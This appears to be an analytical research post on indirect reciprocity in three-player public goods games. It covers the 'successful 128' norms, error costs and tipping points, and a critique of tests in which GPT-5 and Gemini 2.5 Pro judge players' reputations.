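In the main version of the theory, random groups of three play a public goods game. Each contribution is one unit (c = 1), and the total is multiplied by a synergy factor R and split equally among all three players. These are the payoffs when R = 2.

| Number who contribute | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
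| 1 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A player who contributes her unit gets R/3 back, for a net loss of 1 − R/3, and each of the other two players gains R/3. The group gains from each contribution because R is greater than 1, but the contributor loses because R is less than 3.

A lower R makes the dilemma harder. At R = 2, Ana gives up 0.33 so that the others gain 1.33 in total, four times her loss. At R = 1.1, she gives up 0.63 so that they gain 0.73.

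### A norm with 12 entries

In pairs, a third-order norm has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 entries, one for each combination of the donor's reputation, the recipient's reputation and the action. With two partners, there are three possible combinations of partners' reputations (both good, one good and one bad, or both bad), so the norm needs 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 entries. A strategy needs six, one for each combination of a player's own reputation and her partners' reputations.

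A group larger than two can include partners with good and bad reputations, which creates a problem that doesn't arise in pairs. If Ana is grouped with Ben, who has a bad reputation, and Carla, who has a good one, contributing rewards Ben, but if she withholds, Carla loses 0.67 (at R = 2) for something Ben did.

### Why one bad partner is enough

Suppose nearly everyone has a good reputation and contributes, so that each player earns R − 1. Ben never contributes. He soon has a bad reputation, and because defectors are rare, his partners are almost always two good players such as Ana and Carla. If they contribute anyway, Ben earns 2R/3. Cooperators elsewhere do better than him only if

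R − 1 > 2R/3,

which means R > 3. The game excludes such values, because contributing would then pay for itself and there would be no dilemma. Ana and Carla therefore have to withhold, which leaves Ben with nothing.

They must also keep their good reputations when they do. Otherwise Ben's presence would give them both bad reputations, and each would then stop cooperation in her next group.

If good players withheld cooperation only when all their partners were bad, a lone defector would almost always go unpunished, because two rare defectors hardly ever land in the same group. That rule is a natural extension of the one for pairs, where a donor refuses when her only partner is bad.

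These requirements fix five of the 12 entries. The table shows the reputation Ana gets in each case.

| Ana's partners | Good Ana contributes | Good Ana withholds | Bad Ana contributes | Bad Ana withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | good | bad | good | bad |
| One good, one bad | either | good | either | either |
| Both bad | either | either | either | either |

The seven open entries allow 2⁷ = 128 norms. Wei and colleagues found that each has exactly one evolutionarily stable cooperative strategy, and they call these combinations of norm and strategy the "successful 128". The open entries matter little for stability because they mostly concern groups with two or more bad members, which are rare while cooperation lasts. In groups of two, the same five requirements give the leading eight.

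The rule also deters a good player from cheating just once. If Ana withholds from two good partners, she saves 1 − R/3 and becomes bad. In the next round her new partners halt, which costs her 2R/3, while she contributes alone to regain her good reputation. Without errors, the lapse leaves her worse off by

2R/3 − (1 − R/3) = R − 1,

so it never pays, however small the gain from cooperation.

### Is the rule necessary?

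Wei and colleagues paired each of the 4,096 possible norms with each of the 64 possible strategies, and checked for each of the 262,144 pairs whether any other strategy could invade. They assumed that players fail to make 2 per cent of the contributions they intend, and that observers wrongly assign a good reputation 2 per cent of the time and a bad one 2 per cent of the time. Universal defection is stable under every norm, so they counted only pairs with a cooperative strategy.

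| R | Stable cooperative pairs | Follow the rule | Break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 656 | 128 | 528 |
| 1.5 | 250 | 128 | 122 |
| 1.1 | 128 | 128 | 0 |
| 1.02 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

At R = 2, four in five of the stable cooperative pairs break the rule, so a norm can be stable without it. These counts do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the rule is "both necessary and sufficient for cooperation to emerge".

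The 128 pairs stand out because they keep payoffs above 90 per cent of the maximum and remain stable when the gains from cooperation are small. At R = 2 and the error rates above, the other 528 pairs achieve less cooperation. Many pairs reached the top level when Wei and colleagues lowered the rate of failed contributions or of false bad labels. The rule is therefore necessary only for norms that must combine high cooperation with stability at low R.

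The rule is not sufficient either. At R = 1.02, 104 of the 128 pairs are no longer stable, and even a stable pair can leave a population stuck with bad reputations. The paper's discussion section calls the rule "necessary but not sufficient".

### What mistakes cost

A single mistake does more damage in a group than in a pair. Call the rate of failed contributions e and the rate of false bad labels m. Under the rule, a player who fails to contribute or gets a false label is usually bad for one round, during which both her partners halt. Ana's contribution is therefore missing if she fails to make it herself, or if either of her two partners is bad. For small error rates, this leaves

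1 − e − 2(e + m) = 1 − 3e − 2m

of the maximum payoff, which is the formula Wei and colleagues derive. With both rates at 2 per cent it gives 90 per cent, and the same reasoning for pairs gives 94 per cent. In a group of ten, where any of nine partners can bring Ana's contribution to a halt, only about two thirds would remain.

Mistakes also let defectors gain a little. To keep them out, R must exceed roughly

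1 + (2/3)g + γ(e + m),

where g is the rate of false good labels and γ is 2, 4/3, 2/3 or 0, depending on the norm. With all error rates at 2 per cent, the four thresholds are 1.09, 1.07, 1.04 and 1.01. That is why all 128 pairs survive at R = 1.1 but only the 24 with γ = 0 survive at 1.02.

The open entries determine γ. Under those 24 norms, good players also stop contributing when both partners are bad. A bad player with one good and one bad partner gets a bad reputation whatever he does, so he has no reason to contribute. A defector then benefits from other people's mistakes only if observers wrongly label him good.

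### Tipping points

Under 12 of the 128 pairs, the outcome depends on how many people have good reputations at the start. If that number is above a tipping point, the population settles into cooperation, but if it is below, almost everyone ends up with a bad reputation and nearly all cooperation stops.

One of these norms makes the mechanism easy to follow. A bad player can recover only by contributing with two good partners, and a good player who meets two bad ones becomes bad whatever she does. When players follow the matching strategy, Ana comes out of a round with a good reputation exactly when at least two of the three group members, herself included, went in with one. If a share h of the population is good, the share after the next round is

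3h² − 2h³.

Without errors, the tipping point is 50 per cent good. If 60 per cent of the population is good, the share rises to 65 per cent, and if 40 per cent is good, it falls to 35 per cent. If observers wrongly turn 5 per cent of good verdicts into bad ones, the tipping point rises to 56 per cent, and the cooperative population settles at 94 per cent good.

Under the standard theory, a player with a bad reputation can recover more easily in pairs than in larger groups, because he needs only one good partner. If 1 per cent of people are good, he meets a good partner in 1 of every 100 rounds, so a few people wrongly labelled good can start a recovery. In a group of three, he needs both partners to be good, which happens in only 1 of every 10,000 rounds.

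Under all 12 pairs, a bad player with two bad partners stays bad whatever he does. In a mixed group, he stays bad if he withholds, and under some of the norms he stays bad even if he contributes. Six of the 12 are among the 24 pairs that best resist defectors. Norms strict enough to deny defectors any benefit can therefore also prevent everyone else from regaining a good reputation.

Bad players are no longer trapped if they can regain a good reputation by contributing alongside two bad partners, because recovery then doesn't depend on finding good partners. Allowing this has almost no downside, since the entry for this case does not affect γ. Eighteen of the 24 most resistant pairs already give bad players some way to recover in such groups.

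Wei and colleagues also suggest limiting false accusations. They report that tipping points appear only when false bad labels are much more common than false good ones. In the case they charted, false bad labels had to be more than about 20 times as common, and in their main examples they were 500 times as common. But the chart covers only one type of norm. Under the norm described above, their equations still give a tipping point just over one half when every error rate is 2 per cent. A way to recover therefore protects all 12 pairs, but balancing the errors does not.

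### Groups of four

With four players, a norm has 16 entries and a strategy has eight, which gives about 16.8 million possible pairs. Wei and colleagues found 3,230 stable cooperative pairs at R = 1.5 and 2,536 at R = 1.3. In both cases, 2,048 of these pairs follow the rule, and they have the highest levels of cooperation. The rule again fixes five entries: everyone should contribute when all three partners are good, and a good player may withhold when exactly one is bad. As with three players, some stable pairs break the rule, and norms that prevent bad players from regaining a good reputation can produce tipping points.

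The argument about a lone defector holds for any group size n. If everyone else keeps contributing, he earns (n − 1)R/n, which is more than the R − 1 he would earn by contributing whenever R is below n. The effect of errors in large groups is harder to predict from groups of three and four.

### Image scoring in groups

Earlier theoretical work found that strictness helps in groups, even under image scoring, the simplest norm. Suzuki and Akiyama (2007), in *Three-person game facilitates indirect reciprocity under image scoring*, studied a population of unconditional helpers, defectors and strict discriminators, who help only if both partners have good reputations. In pairs, unconditional helpers can invade discriminators. In groups of three, an unconditional helper is often grouped with a discriminator who has a bad reputation, and if the third player is also a discriminator, that player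 helps neither of them. Discriminators can therefore resist invasion by unconditional helpers if the cost-to-benefit ratio is neither very small nor too large.

A population of only strict discriminators soon stops cooperating. Everyone starts with a good reputation, but under image scoring each refusal gives the refuser a bad one. If 1 per cent of intended help fails, the share of good players is 0.99 times the square of the previous round's share. That share falls to 53 per cent in round 7 and below 1 per cent in round 10.

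Cooperation lasts only when discriminators coexist with unconditional helpers. The helpers maintain enough good reputations, and the discriminators keep defectors out. This mixture eventually collapses in pairs but recovers from a disturbance in groups of three. With an average of 20 rounds, the mixture requires a cost below about 0.4 of the benefit. In the public goods game, that corresponds to R above about 1.67, far more than the successful 128 need.

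The stability of discriminators in this model also depends on the assumptions that they face only two rival strategies and that everyone begins each generation with a good reputation. Wei and colleagues let every strategy compete after reputations have settled. Image scoring then has the same flaw as in pairs, which is that if contributing is worthwhile in an all-good group, it is also worthwhile alongside a defector.

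Suzuki and Akiyama (2008) showed in *Evolutionary stability of first-order-information indirect reciprocity in sizable groups* that the result for discriminators extends to larger groups. But stability is not guaranteed. In their simulations of groups of four with a very low cost of helping, reported in *Evolutionary phenomena of indirect reciprocity in n-person games*, strict discriminators replaced defectors and then gave way to more generous strategies, which defectors exploited in turn.

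### Larger groups with private opinions

The strict rule does much worse in an earlier model by the same research group. In *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023), players treat their partners as one recipient with a single reputation. A player considers the group good if she thinks at least a share λ of the other members are good, then applies one of the leading eight norms. In a group of ten, "one bad, halt" corresponds to a λ above 8/9.

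The population had 60 members, each with private opinions. People outside a group saw its game 90 per cent of the time and misread 5 per cent of the actions they saw. A moderate λ sustained cooperation best under all eight norms. Defectors went unpunished when λ was low. When it was high, players often wrongly punished others for justified refusals, and cooperation survived almost only where contributors got back more than they put in, so that reputation was hardly needed.

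Group size helps to explain this. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that Ana thinks well of each of her nine partners, independently of the others. She then finds all nine good only 63 per cent of the time, even if none of them is a defector, but she finds at least six good more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Private opinions make the strict rule more damaging, because an observer may not know which partner Ana doubted and may condemn her for not cooperating.

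Disagreement persists at a moderate threshold. Under six of the eight norms, players who followed the norm thought worst of one another at an intermediate λ, where small differences of opinion could decide whether a group counted as good. The moderate threshold still worked best because it let these players punish defectors without giving up too much cooperation among themselves.

The model also shows that letting bad players regain a good reputation by withholding contributions helps defectors, so it is safer to let them regain it by contributing. Under simple standing, stern judging and two other leading eight norms, a bad player can become good by refusing to contribute to a bad group. At λ = 0.9, more than 70 per cent of unconditional defectors had good reputations under these four norms. The other four norms do not allow this, and they could sustain cooperation even when contributors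 got back less than half of what they gave. Similarly, in the theory for groups of three, every norm with the highest γ, and so the least resistance to defectors, lets a bad player become good by withholding in a mixed group.

In another test, everyone followed the same norm but could switch between a λ of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. Under stern judging, the strictest threshold took over when returns were low, and cooperation fell to around 30 per cent. Under simple standing, everyone kept cooperating. Stern judging judges people harshly for helping bad recipients, which was an advantage in pairs with public reputations but a disadvantage here.

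The two models differ in group size, in whether opinions are private and in which strategies compete, so comparing them does not show how much each difference matters. Testing "one bad, halt" with private opinions in groups of three would help to separate these effects.

### Punishing without stopping the project

Strict and moderate thresholds both harm good players when their group stops cooperating. Several other models avoid this by separating punishment from contribution.

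In the simulations in *Reputation based on punishment rather than generosity allows for evolution of cooperation* (dos Santos and Wedekind, 2015), players could pay to fine defectors after each public goods game. Cooperation rarely developed in larger groups when players had reputations only for contributing, but it developed more often and tolerated more errors when they had reputations for punishing. Knowing that one partner contributes gives a player no immediate reason to contribute. But if she knows that one partner will fine her for defecting by more than the net cost of contributing, she does better by contributing, even without knowing anyone else's reputation. That net cost is 0.33 in the three-player game at R = 2.

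Cooperation could still collapse in these simulations. Unconditional contributors who punished sometimes replaced the discriminators. Contributors who did not punish then replaced these punishers, and defectors took over afterward.

Dos Santos and Wedekind doubted that norms that excuse justified refusals would work in large groups, because an observer has to know the reputations of all the actor's partners. Wei and colleagues show that such norms can work in groups of three and four, but they assume everyone knows these reputations.

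People can also punish a free rider in later encounters. In Panchanathan and Boyd's model (*Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*), people who don't contribute to the public good lose the one-to-one help they would otherwise receive. Ana can then contribute to the group and later refuse to help Ben, without hurting Carla. A published reply, *Human cooperation*, disputes whether this solves the problem of people who leave the punishing to others.

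Groups can also form so that good players rarely meet bad ones. Nax, Perc and colleagues (2015), in *Stability of cooperation under image scoring in group interactions*, assumed that players are sorted into groups by their scores. If scores reflected each player's own contributions, cooperators ended up together and cooperation spread. Defectors eventually took over if scores reflected only the group's performance, because they shared the credit for their partners' contributions. In large populations, cooperation could spread even when only a small fraction of scores reflected individual conduct.

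## How do language models judge players in groups of three?

Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-person public goods game. Given only basic information, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding almost regardless of who else was in the group, which is close to image scoring. When the prompt included advice about justified punishment, the models excused withholding more often, mainly when both partners had bad reputations. They seldom excused a good player who withheld because one partner was bad, although the rule "all good, help; one bad, halt" depends on excusing that player.

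### One case at a time

Wei and colleagues ran the tests between September and December 2025. Each query described Ana's own reputation, how many of her two partners had good reputations, and whether she contributed. The 12 possible combinations are the entries of a norm for groups of three. The model answered 1 for approval or 0 for disapproval, and gave a reason of at most 15 words. Wei and colleagues ran every query 50 times, so each entry in a model's norm is the share of the 50 answers that were approvals.

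They used three different prompts. In the main version, the two actions had the neutral labels X and Y, and in a second version they had the labels "cooperate" and "defect". That makes 72 different queries and 7,200 answers from the two models, assuming that the synergy factor R stayed the same throughout. (The printed prompt has a blank for R, and the description of the experiment does not give its value.)

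Because the queries included Ana's own reputation, they could reveal a third-order norm, unlike the stories about pairs.

### What each prompt gives away

The basic prompt tells the model to consider how the action treats people with different "status tags", how the actor's own tag affects what others expect of her, and the possible costs and benefits. It therefore draws attention to reputations without specifying in which direction they should affect the judgment. It also states that contributing costs 1 unit and that R determines how much the shared outcome grows as more people contribute.

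The printed example does not mention that players who withhold get the same share as everyone else, or that the verdict will affect how others treat Ana later. A model would have to infer why excusing a refusal could help cooperation.

The leading eight prompt adds two rules from the theory of pairs and presents them as non-binding inspiration. One is to approve of helping a good recipient and disapprove of refusing one, whatever the actor's reputation. The other is to approve when a good actor refuses a bad recipient. These rules cover all five entries that the leading eight share, so a model judging pairs can match those entries just by following the prompt.

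The two rules conflict when a group includes both good and bad partners. Suppose Ana's partners are Ben, who is bad, and Carla, who is good. If Ana withholds help, she refuses both. Under one rule, she is bad for refusing Carla, but under the other, refusing Ben is justified. The prompt doesn't specify which rule takes priority, so a model's judgment that Ana is bad doesn't contradict the prompt.

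The moral information prompt gives the model a goal instead of the rules for pairs. The model should look for rules that sustain cooperation over time in repeated three-player encounters and deter free riding. According to the prompt, this does not mean approving of every contribution, and withholding from people with a negative status can be acceptable if the aim is to deter exploitation. This wording gives the model the idea of justified defection, and it applies whether one or both partners have a negative status.

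But the query never includes Ana's aim, only that she withheld, so the model has to guess whether she was punishing Ben or keeping her unit. The same prompt also includes an instruction to treat all participants fairly, which is a reason to count Carla's loss against Ana.

### The verdicts

Under the basic prompt, the models' judgments hardly depended on anyone's reputation, including Ana's own. Image scoring matches four of the five entries that "all good, help; one bad, halt" requires, because those four apply when both partners are good. It differs on the fifth, where a good player withholds help when one partner is good and the other is bad.

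Both richer prompts changed the models' verdicts most when both of Ana's partners were bad. In those groups, the models approved less often of a good player who contributed and more often of a player who withheld. In mixed groups, they approved of a good player who withheld in fewer than half of runs. The pattern was much the same with the labels "cooperate" and "defect", and Wei and colleagues describe approval of a good player who defected in a mixed group as rare with those labels.

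The largest changes were in groups with two bad partners, which matter little for stability because they are rare while cooperation lasts. The models may have extended the rule for pairs to groups in which every partner is bad.

The models also became more willing to excuse withholding by bad players, although the leading eight prompt allows this only for good players. This makes little difference while defectors are rare, but once they are common, the excuse lets defectors regain a good reputation without contributing.

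In the study of pairs, the "motivation" instruction gave the models a goal and moved all four towards image scoring. The moral information prompt also gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a goal, but it moved them away from image scoring, probably because it also told them that withholding can be acceptable. If so, the models can apply an exception they are given, but this is no evidence that they would work it out from the goal alone.

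### Are the models too forgiving?

Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are "overly forgiving" and unreliable at preventing exploitation in the long run. "Forgiving" describes only part of the pattern, because the models are lenient towards people who keep contributing alongside a free rider but strict towards people who stop. They disapprove of Ben when he withholds from two good partners, as the theory requires, but they mostly don't excuse Ana for withholding in response.

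Wei and colleagues claim that cooperation would be vulnerable because of the missing entry in the norm, and simple arithmetic supports this. Unlike Pires and colleagues, who studied pairs, they did not simulate a population that uses the models' verdicts.

Suppose that nearly everyone is good and that Ben has a bad reputation by mistake. Ana and Carla are in his group, and both withhold. If observers excuse each refusal with probability p, then on average

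2(1 − p)

people leave the group with a new bad reputation. Ben regains his good one by contributing. If p is below one half, each bad reputation therefore produces more than one new one, and bad reputations spread. At p = 0.2, for example, ten people with bad reputations lead to 16 in the next round.

How far they spread depends on the other entries. Let s be the probability that observers excuse someone who withholds from two bad partners. Suppose that everyone contributes only when both partners are good, and that observers approve of every contribution and condemn anyone who withholds from two good partners. If a share h of the population is good, the share after the next round is

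h² + 2h(1 − h)p + (1 − h)²s.

With the invented values p = 0.2 and s = 0.8, which fit the pattern Wei and colleagues describe, a few mistakes are enough to reduce the share of players with good reputations to 57 per cent. Players then contribute only about a third of the time.

People might avoid this by contributing even when Ben is in the group. At R = 2, withholding raises Ana's payoff by 0.33, but a bad reputation lowers it by 1.33 in the next round. She therefore does better to contribute if observers approve of contributing at least 25 percentage points more often than they approve of withholding. But if good players contribute alongside a real defector, defection spreads.

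Either way, cooperation suffers if observers excuse only a minority of these refusals. The calculation leaves out many things, including strategies that respond to a player's own reputation. A proper test would be easy to run, because Wei and colleagues' reputation equations already allow probabilities between 0 and 1. They could put the models' 12 approval rates directly into those equations.

The theory is also only one standard for judging the verdicts. Ana's refusal also hurts Carla, so an observer who cares about Carla has a good reason to disapprove, even after noticing that Ben is a free rider. Such an observer would excuse refusals mainly when both partners are bad, as the models did under the richer prompts. The results can't distinguish concern for Carla from a failure to see why Ben should get nothing. The models' short reasons might help distinguish the two, but Wei and colleagues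 do not report analyzing them.

### Neutral labels, loaded descriptions

The labels X and Y were meant to keep words like "cooperate" from influencing the models. But the prompt describes X as choosing to "voluntarily shoulder a personal burden to enable a shared group outcome", which few readers would consider neutral, and Y as choosing not to shoulder the burden and not to enable the outcome.

The description also makes withholding look worse than it is in the game. If Ana withholds and Carla contributes, there is still a shared pot, though a smaller one, but a model could reasonably read Y as preventing the outcome altogether. Some of the disapproval may come from this wording rather than from how the model judges reputation.

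The second version changed only the labels and kept the same descriptions. Its similar results suggest that the word "defect" adds little once the prompt explains what Y means, but they don't show whether the explanation itself affects the judgments. A more neutral prompt would give only the payoffs for each combination of choices. Tewolde and colleagues did something similar when they tested models as players, using meaningless tags for the actions and no familiar names for the games.

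The question at the end may have had the opposite effect. The model has to decide whether the action is "acceptable", which doesn't require it to be admirable. Declining a voluntary burden, for example, is often acceptable. Pires and colleagues instead asked whether the donor was good or bad, which is closer to assigning a reputation. The word "acceptable" should make a refusal easier to excuse, so it probably doesn't explain why the models excused so few refusals. But it could make their approval of contributions look like stronger praise than it was.

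"Status tag" is also ambiguous. The leading eight prompt includes an explanation that a good tag means earlier approval, but the basic prompt does not. A model might interpret "status" as social rank and judge it unfair to treat people differently because of it. It would then ignore the tags, and its verdicts would look like image scoring.

### Fifty runs and the temperature setting

Wei and colleagues report that they set the temperature to 0 for both models, which is puzzling for GPT-5. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2* lists GPT-5 among the models that return an error when a request includes a temperature setting. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer who had tried 0.1 posted the error message, according to which these models accept only the default value of 1.

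Wei and colleagues name the model only as GPT-5. They may have used a chat version that accepts the setting, or software that removed the setting before sending the request. OpenAI's restriction does not affect Gemini.

The meaning of an approval rate depends on the temperature setting. At a temperature of 0, the answers should hardly vary, so 50 runs would add little information to a single run. A rate of 20 per cent would then reflect small irregularities in the computing, in a case where the model was close to undecided. At a temperature of 1, chance plays a larger part, and the rate estimates how often the model approves. That estimate is still imprecise with 50 runs. If the model approves in 10 of them, its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 per cent.

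Every case had one description, repeated 50 times, so neither setting shows how different wording would change the verdicts. Wording made a large difference in the study of pairs.

### Does group size change the verdicts?

In Pires and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash excused about 70 per cent of refusals to help a bad recipient. Their successors, judging groups of three under the basic prompt, excused hardly any refusals. The two studies differ in too many ways to establish either that groups make models stricter or that newer models have gone back to image scoring.

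| | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 21, the newest from February 2025 | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Situation | One person asks another for help | Abstract game with a shared outcome |
| Question | Is the donor good or bad? | Is the action acceptable? |
| Actor's own reputation | Left out | Included |
| Advice to consider reputation | None in the standard stories | In every prompt |
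| Stated cost | In some stories | In every query |
| Variety | 43,200 different stories | 12 cases for each prompt and set of labels, 50 runs each |
| Who loses from a refusal | The recipient | Both partners |

The stated cost alone could account for much of the gap. Pires and colleagues found that, in pairs, models were much less willing to excuse refusing to help a bad recipient when given a concrete request with stated costs. Every query about groups stated the cost of contributing and described contributing as a burden that helps everyone.

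To isolate the effect of group size, an experiment would have to ask the same models to judge both pairs and groups of three, using the same prompt wording and final question. Wei and colleagues included rules for pairs in one prompt but never asked their models to judge a pair.

The payoffs would need to match too. In a two-player public goods game with R = 4/3, the contributor loses 0.33 and her partner gains 0.67. These are the same amounts per person as in a group of three with R = 2, but her contribution gives others only half as much in total because there is one partner instead of two. With R = 1.6, the partner gains four times what the contributor loses, which is the same ratio of total gain to loss as in the larger group. Running both versions would show whether the choice of R matters.

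Three comparisons would then answer separate questions:

- **A pair with a bad partner and a group with two bad partners.** Nobody innocent suffers in either case, so a difference would come from the number of people.
- **A group with two bad partners and a mixed group.** The size is the same, so a difference would come from replacing a bad partner with Carla.
- **A mixed group in which Ana can refuse Ben alone.** If models excused her here but not in the ordinary game, their objection would be to Carla's loss.

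Each case would need many different stories, and the models should judge both whether the action is acceptable and whether the actor deserves a good reputation. Giving the same cases to people would also help. The human experiments on justified defection described earlier involved only two parties, so they don't show whether people would excuse Ana in a mixed group.

### Other studies of reputation in groups

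In April 2026, Wei and colleagues wrote that no one had systematically analysed how language models judge behaviour in groups. No other study from 2026 seems to have measured which reputations models assign in groups of three or more. A few studies test how models themselves behave in groups, and some of these include reputations.

CoopEval comes closest to testing this, because models in its three-player public goods game could see their partners' past choices, but they only decided whether to contribute and did not judge anyone. Contributions stayed low, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that dealing with several partners at once makes this game harder. The models' written reasoning mentioned their own gain in around 90 per cent of decisions, with less attention to how their choices might influence others.

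Tewolde and colleagues calculate that the settings they used could in principle sustain cooperation in all four of their games. They leave for future work a reputation system that itself labels actions good or bad. With such a system, researchers could test whether models contribute more when the labels follow "all good, help; one bad, halt" than when they follow image scoring.

RepuNet, the system in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, goes further in letting agents form opinions. In one of its three scenarios, agents choose whether to take part in sharing a collective resource. After an encounter, an agent describes the other agent in writing and scores it from −1 to 1. Each reputation also records the scenario and the agent's role, since an agent can be reliable in one role but not in another. The agents make these judgments without a fixed rule, so they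 must be using some norm of their own.

Agents with RepuNet kept cooperating in this scenario, while cooperation collapsed without it. But the agents also gossiped and chose whom to stay connected to, so we can't tell from this result how they judged a refusal in a mixed group. Someone could find out by sorting their scores by what each agent did and who else was involved.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses groups of three without reputation labels. Its agents play a repeated public goods game and see the group's whole history, so they can respond to what their own partners did earlier, which is direct reciprocity. By contrast, agents in the gossip system that Zhu and colleagues built judge one another in public but always meet in pairs, so refusing to cooperate never hurts a bystander.
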